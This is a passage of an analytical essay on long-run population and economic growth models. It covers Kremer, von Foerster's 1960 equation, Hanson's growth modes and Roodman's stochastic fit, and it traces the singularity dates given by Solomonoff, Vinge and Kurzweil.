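In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly to new technology. His fuller version limits how fast population can grow and makes the growth rate depend on income. Among very poor people, more income speeds up population growth. Above an income he calls y*, more income slows population growth because richer parents have fewer children. Economists have suggested that this is partly because parents with higher wages give up more pay for each hour they spend raising a child, particularly as women's pay rises relative to men's, and partly because people stay in education for longer.

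In the fuller model, the acceleration ends without famine or a shortage of land. As population rises, technology improves faster, so population must also grow faster to keep income constant. But it grows faster only if income is slightly higher, so income creeps up until it reaches y*, where population growth is at its maximum. After that, technology outpaces population, incomes rise quickly and population growth falls.

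Kremer's figures put the turning point at about the right time. On his line, growth should reach 2% a year at a population of 3.8 billion. The world reached that population in the early 1970s, and 2% is about as fast as world population has ever grown. Both numbers come from the same historical record, so this agreement shows only that the model is consistent. At today's population of over 8 billion, the line gives growth of more than 4% a year.

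Demographers call this turn the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. In between, births far outnumber deaths, so growth is fastest shortly before it declines. Johansen and Sornette put the peak growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1970, while in Kremer's figures the highest average rate is 2.0%, in the 1960s. The rate is now a little under 0.9%. Yakovenko cites the United Nations' 2024 projections, in which the population itself peaks in the mid-2080s. He notes that between 2017 and 2022 the UN lowered its forecasts and moved the peak earlier.

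New ideas continued to raise output during the transition. But extra output no longer led to extra children, and most of it went into higher living standards. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes how the average standard of living rose very little for thousands of years, then dramatically in less than two centuries.

The 1960 debate considered whether population growth would end in famine or in a deadly crush of people. Neither had happened by 2026, because people with more than enough food chose to have smaller families.

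### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, an April 2019 essay on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander says that population left the hyperbola in 1961, just after von Foerster had published it. He argues that the world economy stopped accelerating at about the same time, because innovation had been speeding up only as long as population growth did. He labels the essay "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

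His date for population can be checked against the table, which compares the average annual growth given by the 1960 equation for each decade with the average in Kremer's data.

| Decade | 1960 equation | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920s | 0.97% | 0.92% |
| 1930s | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| 1940s | 1.21% | 1.28% |
| 1950s | 1.38% | 1.82% |
| 1960s | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970s | 1.91% | 1.86% |
| 1980s | 2.38% | 1.81% |

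The equation fits world population remarkably well up to 1950. For the next twenty years population grew faster than the equation predicts, probably because death rates had dropped and birth rates had not yet followed. Growth fell slightly behind the prediction in the 1970s and far behind it in the 1980s. Alexander's date of 1961 is therefore more than a decade too early for the fall below the curve. He is closer if "cancelled" means that the growth rate stopped rising, which happened some time between 1960 and 1970.

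A single year also hides large differences between countries. Alexander himself says that Britain had left its hyperbola by about 1900, well before the world as a whole did.

The fall in family size explains the timing of the slowdown better than the biological limit Alexander also mentions. He says that even with unlimited food, a population can't more than double every generation. But a population growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, which is longer than a generation, so world population growth slowed before it reached that limit.

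The economic half of his argument has a gap. He expects economic growth to hold steady once population no longer grows hyperbolically. In Kremer's simple equation, though, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, so the rise from 3 billion to 8 billion since 1960 should have made it improve about 2.7 times as fast. Nothing like that was visible in the early decades. Kremer reports an argument Jones made in 1992, that productivity growth after the Second World War had been constant or falling and that the simple equation was therefore wrong. Jones proposed

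dA/dt = gNA^φ

with φ below 1, so that existing technology helps research less than the simple equation assumes. If population grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology then settles at n/(1−φ). If population stops growing, technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate declines towards zero.

Permanently steady growth therefore requires either φ = 1 with a constant population, or φ below 1 with a population that grows exponentially for ever. Neither describes the world since 1960. If Jones is right, the demographic transition did more than end the acceleration, and technological progress should eventually slow down as well. Alexander does suggest that some stagnation may follow. (He also thinks AI could restart the acceleration, if money can buy artificial researchers.)

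### Rounding off an infinity

By 2001 population growth had been slowing for three decades. Johansen and Sornette nevertheless put the critical time at 2052, plus or minus ten years, and argued that a finite system should be expected to slow down near a singularity. They compared it to a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised equations, the coin turns ever faster and makes infinitely many turns before stopping at a finite time. A real coin also speeds up, until friction dominates and abruptly stops it. They dated the start of the population slowdown to 1970, about 80 years before the critical time. That interval is only 4% of a two-thousand-year record, and they concluded that humanity may already be in transition to a new regime.

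The 1960 article also compared its extrapolation with the length of the record, which is misleading here too. Between the year 1 and 1970, the time left until 2052 shrank from about 2,050 years to about 80, a factor of 25. In a dripping tap, as the neck of water thins from a millimetre to 100 nanometres, the time left before it breaks shrinks by a factor of about a million. Population left its curve so early that the curve gives very little information about 2052.

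The claim is also hard to test. Continued acceleration in population growth would have supported a coming singularity, but Johansen and Sornette count the slowdown as support too. Their scenarios for the new regime include a severe recession on a dying planet, a balance with nature in a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, which might lead to another singularity centuries later. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen interprets a similar extrapolation, to about 2040, as the arrival of a "Global Brain", a superintelligent web that would serve all of humanity. If these authors mean only that the growth law had to change, they are right, but for population it had already changed by the time they wrote.

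It is also possible to build the rounding-off into the equation. Yakovenko compares his own version with an earlier one by the physicist Sergei Kapitza. Let T be the time left and w a width in years. The pure hyperbola is N = C/T, where C is a constant. Kapitza changed the rate of increase to

dN/dt = C/(T² + w²)

so the yearly increase is largest at the old critical time, after which the population levels off. Yakovenko changes the population itself to

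N = C/√(T² + w²)

so it peaks at the critical time and then falls as quickly as it rose. As long as T is much larger than w, all three curves are nearly the same. With Yakovenko's values (a critical time of 2030 and a w of 32 years), his curve was only 3% below the pure hyperbola in 1900. No census could have shown whether the population was heading for infinity, a plateau or a steep decline.

Yakovenko also divides the past differently from Kremer, who fits one line to all of history. In his account, growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, when population multiplied by 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700, when it switched to a hyperbola about four times as steep. Yakovenko attributes the switch to fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. Population has been below the hyperbola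 since 2000.

Yakovenko also suggests why the hyperbola ended. On a hyperbola, the growth time, which is one over the growth rate, equals the number of years left until the singularity. It was 300 years in 1730 and would be only a few now if population had stayed on the curve. In physics, a pattern that repeats at many scales usually breaks down at some smallest scale, as turbulence does where the liquid's viscosity takes over. Yakovenko suggests that for population the smallest scale is a human lifetime, since a society can't keep changing faster than its people live and die. With w at 32 years, the shortest growth time on his curve is 64 years, which is about a lifetime.

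The growth rates do not support this. A growth time of 64 years means growth of 1.6% a year, and his curve reaches that maximum in 1998. Actual growth peaked around three decades earlier at 2.0 or 2.1%, a growth time of about 50 years, which is faster than the proposed limit allows. The curve matches the population totals closely but gets the growth rate wrong, much as the 1960 equation did around 1990. It is also not obvious why a whole lifetime should set the limit, when most people have their children in the first half of it.

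Yakovenko's curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. To reach that peak from his mid-2023 figure of 8.06 billion, the population would have to grow by an average of about 0.3% a year, a third of the current rate. At the current rate, it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. He writes that a delay of a decade or two would be minuscule on the scale of human history. That is a fair defence of his claim that growth is ending, but allowing for such a delay makes the 2030 date far less meaningful.

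### Dates that move with the data

For a hyperbola with ε = 1, a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the critical time. Yakovenko recommends this graph because it shows at a glance where the hyperbola begins and ends. It also shows how fragile the dates are, because any two population figures define a line and therefore a critical time. The table lists critical times calculated this way from Kremer's population figures and Yakovenko's figure for 2023.

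| Figures used | Critical time |
| --- | --- |
| 1700 and 1800 | 2010 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 2024 |
| 1900 and 1950 | 2041 |
| 1950 and 1970 | 2013 |
| 1970 and 1990 | 2035 |
| 1990 and 2023 | 2089 |

A line fitted to many points is more stable than one drawn through two, but both have to be extended past the data to reach zero, so a small error in slope moves the date by years or decades. In the last row, the growth law itself has changed. The critical time calculated from recent data is about as far away now as von Foerster and his students' date was when they published it in 1960.

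The date also depends on the formula. Johansen and Sornette first fitted a plain power law to world population, which put the critical time at 2078. They then added ripples that get shorter as the critical time approaches, a pattern seen in some physical systems before a rupture, and got a best fit of 2056 and a second solution of 2079. To get their final range, 2052 plus or minus ten years, they repeated the rippled fit on eight versions of the data with different start and end points, then left out the version that ended in 1970 because its result was too different. The ten years therefore reflect only how much the date varied across the other seven versions under one formula, while changing the formula moves the date by about 20 years.

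Johansen and Sornette also got 2053 from the Dow Jones share index, and they take the agreement as a sign that population and the economy accelerate together. They may be right, but the agreement is less striking than it looks, because they had discarded most of their fits to the index for having parameters outside the range they considered reasonable.

With enough data sets and formulas, some critical times will fall close to an important event by chance. The fit to world output, for example, gave a doomsday in 2005, three years before the financial crisis of 2008. Bellina and colleagues call that match essentially coincidental and consider it almost impossible to estimate any critical time reliably. They also reject Johansen and Sornette's idea that a critical time warns of a coming slowdown. The simple models contain no limiting factors, so the date at which they go to infinity has practically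 nothing to do with when a real limit takes effect. This holds for population, where the limiting factor turned out to be family size, which is not in the 1960 equation.

Bellina and colleagues also make a weaker objection. They point out that a model can reach infinity only if it treats time as continuous, not if it moves forward in separate steps such as years. This is correct but makes little practical difference. If the 1960 equation runs in yearly steps from a population of 179 billion, the population after five steps is finite but more than three million times as large, which is just as impossible as an infinite one.

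The forecast failed mainly because the record up to 1960 contained very little about what whole populations do once they are rich. The hyperbola depended on people turning extra output into extra children, and for nearly all of the two thousand years on record, nearly everyone was poor. Even a perfect fit to that record could not have revealed the slowdown. A good fit was evidence that the feedback had operated under those conditions, but not that the law would hold for another century, in which incomes would be higher than any large population had ever had.

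## World output since prehistory: one accelerating curve or a series of growth modes

Population stopped following the hyperbola when extra output no longer led to extra children, but output kept growing. World product, humanity's estimated total economic output in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Almost everyone agrees that growth has sped up enormously, but not on how it did so. World product may have followed one growth law all along, with a feedback exponent above zero and therefore a critical time. Or it may have grown exponentially for long periods at a rate that jumped two or three times, in which case there is no critical time.

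### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson made a detailed case for jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000), which models two million years of world product. He started with a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates, and ended up with 54 data points.

His model adds up several exponentials, each representing a growth mode, or way of making a living. All of them exist from the start, but a faster-growing one begins so small that it makes no difference for a long time. Eventually it overtakes the slower ones, after which the whole economy grows at its rate.

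Four exponentials fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%. Their doubling times were 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. Hanson took the first two for hunting and farming and the last for industry, but he had trouble interpreting the 58-year one. It seemed to be there only because the passage from farming to industry was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried combining neighbouring modes x and y as

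(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode more sudden, and an a close to zero spreads it over many doublings. Three modes then fitted slightly better than four had. These are the figures from his version of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Growth in world product due to the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
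| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 580-fold so far |

For the switch from hunting to farming, a was 2.4. Hanson thought a sharp switch made sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. For the switch to industry, a was 0.094, and the two modes helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and farms used technology developed in factories.

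The surprising date of 2020 follows from that very gradual switch. When two modes are equal in size, the combined growth rate is the average of their separate rates. So by this fit the world economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years in 2020, with the doubling time eventually falling to 6.3 years. In fact the latest doubling took 19 years, so if a 6.3-year industrial mode exists, it is arriving much later than the fit predicts. DeLong's series raises annual growth since 1800 by an average of about 0.7 percentage points to allow for better and more varied goods, but even that only shortens the latest doubling time to 16 years.

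Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours his growth-mode models less than it seems to, because each has eight adjustable constants, against at most three for a hyperbola, and extra constants nearly always improve a fit.

The two readings also differ less than they seem to. On a plot of growth rate against size, with both axes logarithmic, each mode is a flat step. Between hunting and farming, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times after world product had doubled 8.9 times. Between farming and industry, it doubled 7.2 times after world product had doubled 7.6 times. A straight line through the steps therefore has a slope of about 0.9, as a hyperbola with ε = 0.9 would. The readings differ on whether growth also speeds up within each step, which is much harder to see in old data than the overall rise.

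### One more step

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. For a third comparison, he added a mode from before humanity, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He admitted that brain size isn't obviously a kind of world product. Applying the three past speed-ups to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gave the next mode a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

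An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67 million times larger in a year, but its size and growth rate are still finite on every date. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a message of March 2000, Hanson said he was basically predicting a "singularity" within a century, although the event he predicted was a regime change.

Hanson's model would give a critical time only if the jumps continued for ever. If each new mode lasted for eight doublings and was 150 times as fast as the one before, the mode with a two-week doubling time would last 16 weeks and its successor 18 hours, and infinitely many modes would fit into less than 17 weeks. Hanson considered an infinite series quite unreasonable and asked only whether there might be one more mode.

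Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy did not grow faster earlier is that some growth modes may be impossible until the economy is large or dense enough, or until some technology is cheap enough. This makes jumps to faster growth plausible but does not show that another is available. He accepted that growth might instead be approaching its fundamental limits.

### A curve with random shocks

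Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the smooth alternative. David Roodman was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which also published his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. His model is roughly

growth rate = sY^ε + δ + a random shock

where Y is world product, s is a positive constant and δ is a small constant that stands mainly for depreciation. (Roodman writes B for ε.) The shocks have lasting effects. If an epidemic delays an invention, Y is lower, so later growth is slower too. An ordinary fit treats each error as a slip that the next data point has forgotten. Here one can rerun history many times from the same start and get a whole distribution of outcomes.

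Roodman's preferred fit uses world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. It gives ε = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median blow-up in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under this fit, the probability that output never blows up is about 10^−69. When he added three older estimates, or used annual figures after 1950, the median ranged from 2041 to 2073.

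The model's tiny probability of no blow-up assumes that its equation holds forever. When Roodman starts the same model a million years ago, the results are strange. Growth has a 98% chance of never taking off, and it took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Humanity may have been lucky, and people may only be able to study economic growth in histories where it took off. The other explanation is that the model is substantially incomplete, which Roodman says it surely is.

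Recent growth is a more practical test. For each period, the table compares the growth rate that his fitted constants give for the economy's starting size, without shocks, with the actual average in his data.

| Period | Fitted law | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
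| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The law's growth rate more than triples over these seven decades, while actual growth peaked in the 1960s and then stayed between 3 and 4%. Roodman found the same pattern when he compared each observation with the range his model had predicted for it. From 1960 on, each observation fell lower in its range than the one before. In the nineteenth century, observations had risen within their ranges as industry spread faster than the model predicted. These trends violate the model's requirement that successive errors be independent.

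The date depends heavily on which growth rate is used. The fitted law gives growth of 7.1% a year in 2019, and output becomes infinite about 25 years later, in 2044, close to Roodman's median. Using the actual growth of the 2010s instead gives about 52 years and a date around 2071. In Roodman's model, expected growth depends only on the present size of the economy, so forty years of slow growth are a run of bad luck with no bearing on next year's growth.

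The projected date has also moved later. Roodman's median estimate was 2031 using data through 2000 and 2047 using data through 2019.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He gives three reasons why the equation must fail before then:

- It treats growth as continuous and lets inventions spread instantly, though he concedes that correcting this would still leave output stupendously large.
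- It has no people in it who change how much they invest as growth explodes.
- It leaves out nature. The sun and the earth's interior supply only so much usable energy. When Roodman simulated an economy whose production runs down its natural resources, output shot up and then fell to zero.

Roodman concludes that the infinities are a sign of instability, which could end in an AI-driven boom or in collapse. Johansen and Sornette reached a similar conclusion from their critical time of 2052, but Roodman puts much less weight on the date.

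Roodman's best argument is theoretical. If people, capital and technology all depend on output, and output depends on all of them, then a model economy almost never grows at a steady percentage rate; it speeds up or runs down. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model, and the most natural candidate is population. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. Roodman therefore suspects that the steady growth of the last two centuries might be a temporary deviation.

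Steady growth might end, but the lack of an explanation for it is weak evidence that it will. The demographic transition is also evidence against a return to accelerating growth, and an equation with a single variable can't represent that transition. For world product to return to Roodman's curve, something would have to make up for slower population growth. Roodman names AI as the most plausible candidate.

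### Estimates from before there were records

Both readings depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman's output series is population multiplied by income per person. For 10,000 BC and earlier, he assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 prices, and by 1500 it reaches only $625. Output growth before 1500 therefore mostly reflects estimated population growth.

Where income figures are missing before 1500, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. DeLong filled the same gaps by assuming that income and population growth were related in antiquity as they were in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 over the first millennium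 AD. Angus Maddison, whose life's work supplies most estimates of historical output, later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

Different authors' population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

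Hanson's prehistoric figures are even less reliable. His estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman redid the multiplication of area by density and got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily agreed that the paper probably contained an error. If the corrected figure is right, the population would have shrunk to the 4 million usually given for 10,000 BC, and the hunting mode would not be a mode of growth. Hanson's other early figure, ten thousand people two million years ago, comes from genetics. Genetic evidence is used to estimate the breeding population from which people today descend, which can be far smaller than the number then alive.

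### Six estimates and two laws

A small example shows how much room these errors leave. The first six rows of the table give Roodman's estimates of world product in billions of 1990 dollars. The ranges use the population uncertainties given in HYDE, a historical database for climate modelling: ±100% in 10,000 BC, ±75% in AD 1 and ±25% in 1700, with linear interpolation between those dates.

The exponential doubles every 860 years, Hanson's figure for farming in his four-mode model. The hyperbola has Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and a critical time of 2100.

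| Year | Estimate | Range | Exponential | Hyperbola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5000 BC | 2.0 | 0.3–3.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1000 BC | 22 | 5–39 | 34 | 11 |
| AD 1 | 78 | 20–137 | 76 | 23 |
| 1000 | 120 | 65–175 | 171 | 73 |
| 1500 | 274 | 189–359 | 255 | 220 |
| 1700 | 397 | 298–496 | 300 | 460 |
| 1820 | 741 | not used | 330 | 880 |
| 1913 | 2,767 | not used | 356 | 1,830 |
| 2019 | 73,640 | not used | 388 | 8,390 |

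Both curves pass through all six ranges, although one reaches infinity in 2100 and the other never does. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2200 also passes through them. A forecaster in 1700 with these estimates could not have chosen between the two laws, yet their forecasts for 2019 differ by a factor of more than 20.

The outcome was nine times the hyperbola's forecast and 190 times the exponential's, so the hyperbola did better. But both readings explain the Industrial Revolution much better in hindsight than they would have predicted it. The hyperbola's exponent, 0.55, comes from a fit that includes the modern figures, and nobody in 1700 would have had a reason to prefer it to zero. Supporters of growth modes can repair the exponential by adding a second one for industry, but nobody could have known its size or speed in 1700 either.

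### Did growth speed up before industry?

One way to test whether growth followed a single accelerating curve or a series of modes is to look only at the period from the beginning of farming to about 1700, before the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate should already have been rising during that period if there was a single curve, but roughly steady if there were separate modes.

Garfinkel used the standard population estimates to estimate ε from 10,000 BC onward, adding later data points one at a time. ε was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible values ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave more weight to growth rates measured over longer intervals, ε was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that point, the result disappeared.

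He also showed why a good fit to the whole record proves little. If an imaginary economy doesn't grow at all before 1700 and then grows at a steady 2%, a regression on its history gives an ε above zero, even though the economy has no feedback. Roodman's statistical test has a related limit. It firmly rejects constant exponential growth over the entire period, but Hanson never claimed that.

Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers estimate a region's past population from the number of remains, such as bones and charcoal, that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. Most of the graphs he examined showed a burst of growth, often attributed to intensive farming, and in many of them the population then levelled off or fell. This pattern looks like a series of steps, but Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the data were practically useless for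 this question.

Paul Christiano replied that random shocks to a smooth law produce similar bursts. He also did a calculation that supports acceleration. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate from 10,000 BC would have multiplied it about 13,000 times before AD 1. That contradicts every estimate, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase before AD 1, which is quite plausible. The case for early acceleration therefore depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1, which Christiano agreed could easily be wrong by enough to invalidate the argument.

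He still preferred the smooth law because it has fewer constants and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel thought the data from those centuries couldn't distinguish a smooth curve from a series of growth modes, since a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much like smooth acceleration.

If a larger population produces more ideas, why did the Industrial Revolution begin in Britain when China had something like 30 times as many people? Christiano answered that a law for the whole world doesn't determine which country goes first, and that a lead of a few centuries is noise on a scale of millennia. That seems right for Britain and China. Garfinkel's comparison of the two Koreas is harder to dismiss. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and the difference in their institutions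 matters far more than any difference in size. If institutions can hold back one country that much, other institutions may once have held back every country. Garfinkel added that before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, animals, wind and water, which put a soft limit on growth.

Roodman replied that economists count institutions as part of "technology", and that a world with more people and more societies tries out more institutions. This answers the objection to the smooth law but makes the law harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then fits. He made a better point about Hanson's alternative, a sum of exponentials. Taken literally, it means that the beginnings of industry were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago. Hanson's sum describes a series of steps well but doesn't explain what causes a step.

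Garfinkel's and Roodman's views ended up fairly similar. Garfinkel accepted that he should have asked whether ε is above zero rather than whether it is exactly 1, while Roodman said he was open to growth that accelerates in episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The estimates show that growth is far faster than it was, but they are too poor to show whether it sped up at all between the first farms and the first factories.

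### What each reading forecasts

World product was $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. If it keeps doubling every 19 years, it will be about $110 trillion in 2030 and $158 trillion in 2040. Roodman's fitted law, without shocks, gives $206 trillion in 2030, $1,790 trillion in 2040, and infinite output in 2044.

The smooth law implies growth of about 10% a year by the end of 2026, and the world economy has grown nowhere near that fast. The model allows for shocks, so a few slow years wouldn't refute it. But slow growth has now lasted more than four decades, and the longer it lasts, the more it looks like a regime change.

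AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth comes in a series of modes, it should be slower than the smooth law predicts for as long as the present mode lasts, and a much faster mode may follow. Steady growth can't count against that forecast until its deadline passes, so the forecast is harder to refute but also less informative.

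A new mode might not show up in world output at first. The economic historian Anton Howes noted in the discussion of Garfinkel's review that a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because nearly all output was agricultural. Christiano gave a modern example, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. It adds little while it is small, but once it makes up a tenth of the economy it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten. A sector that keeps up such a pace as it grows would therefore be an earlier sign of a new mode than a change in the world total. Hanson pointed out, however, that most fast-growing sectors slow down long before they are large enough to move that total.

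There are other candidates for what comes next. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. For the distant past, his model gives a series of straight lines with different slopes. This is also a history of regime changes, but the percentage growth rate falls within each regime. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasters' predictions match it. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones who criticised Kremer's equation.) DeLong (2013), whose series Hanson used, agrees with the statistician Shalizi in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that the singularity already happened, in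 the long nineteenth century.

We can't use past jumps to decide between these possibilities, because world product has jumped only twice, or three times if we include brain growth. Garfinkel thinks the count of two alone should make another jump more likely than not, at some unspecified time. Even that assumes we can learn about the next jump from the causes of the earlier ones, but farming and industry have little in common except that growth was faster afterwards.

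Hanson's own forecasts show how weakly two or three past cases constrain a prediction. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998, he expected the next mode to double the economy every one month to four years. By May 2000 he preferred one to three weeks, and the December 2000 version of his paper put the doubling time in days. He had changed his model over a period when the economy itself changed little. His dates varied even more. In May 2000 he assumed that the present mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier one. Under that assumption, the sum of four exponentials put the end of the present mode in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode he used. The three-mode version, which he preferred, gave 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed without a jump in growth.

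## Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045: dates for a technological singularity

Hanson and Roodman took their dates from economic history, while the two best-known dates for a technological singularity come from the falling price of computing. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created after 2030. Since his 2005 book, Ray Kurzweil has predicted a singularity in 2045. Neither claimed that anything would become infinite on his date.

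### From an obituary to an "infinity point"

In a long obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) describes his conversation with von Neumann in only one sentence. It mentions a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue", but gives no quantity, growth law or year. The previous sentence quotes von Neumann directly, but this one has no quotation marks, so readers cannot tell which man chose the word. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* nevertheless presents it as von Neumann's statement. Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

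In mathematics, Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" means a point near which a function doesn't settle towards any value, or even towards infinity as 1/x does near x = 0. For example, e^(1/x) goes to infinity as x approaches 0 from above and to zero as x approaches 0 from below. If x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as you like to every value. Taken technically, the phrase suggests wild unpredictability more than infinite progress, though Ulam probably didn't mean it so exactly.

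An actual infinity appears in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on machine learning, considered what would happen once machines could do computer science. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. (R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much capacity as the human community has.) Then

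dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation has money adding researchers, and adding more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human researchers alone would double x every four years. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gets rid of x:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

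When c is large, the c² term dominates, which gives the growth law with ε = 1. For any positive R, c then reaches infinity in a finite time. Spending has surprisingly little effect on how long this takes. Cutting R a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, lengthens the wait from under five years to a little over 21.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly a computer science community, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R 0.1, and the equation reaches what he called the "infinity point" after about 11 years. That would be 2036, provided someone has by then built a machine that solves problems as well as a person. In an afterthought, he said his hardware cost might be three to ten times too low. With costs halving every four years, that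 would delay the date by 6 to 13 years, though he thought another error might cancel the delay.

He did not expect an infinity, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He predicted only a growth factor of at least 100. But in his equation, c passes 100 about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so it hardly matters under hyperbolic growth whether a date refers to infinity or to some very high level. The choice of level matters much more under exponential growth, which reaches different levels at widely separated dates.

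### Vinge's range

Vinge's first published piece on the singularity appeared in the magazine Omni in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* on his website. The piece, which Transpolitica quotes, describes a "stone wall" across any clear view of the future, "not very far down the road". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A colleague, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a date that kept moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

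2030 is the late end of Vinge's range, and the event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge thought it might come from AI, computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biology. He based the timing largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He also reports a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. That gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range, although he doesn't claim to have calculated it that way.

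In Vinge's argument, animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads first. Superhuman minds would run such trials much faster again, and could design still better minds on a still shorter time scale, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Old forecasting models, which assume that people do all the inventing, would then no longer apply.

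This is a regime change, in which the driver of growth changes. Vinge calls the result an "exponential runaway", and a true exponential has a finite value on every date.

Vinge thinks speed is only part of the difficulty. He separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, and he doubts that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. A forecaster might allow for faster minds by expecting the same inventions sooner, but may lack the ideas needed to describe what better minds do.

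Vinge's symposium paper describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version published in *Whole Earth Review* later that year, changes this to "our old models". The revised claim is better because it leaves room for new models. Vinge goes on to discuss at some length what might follow the singularity, including human extinction and minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves.

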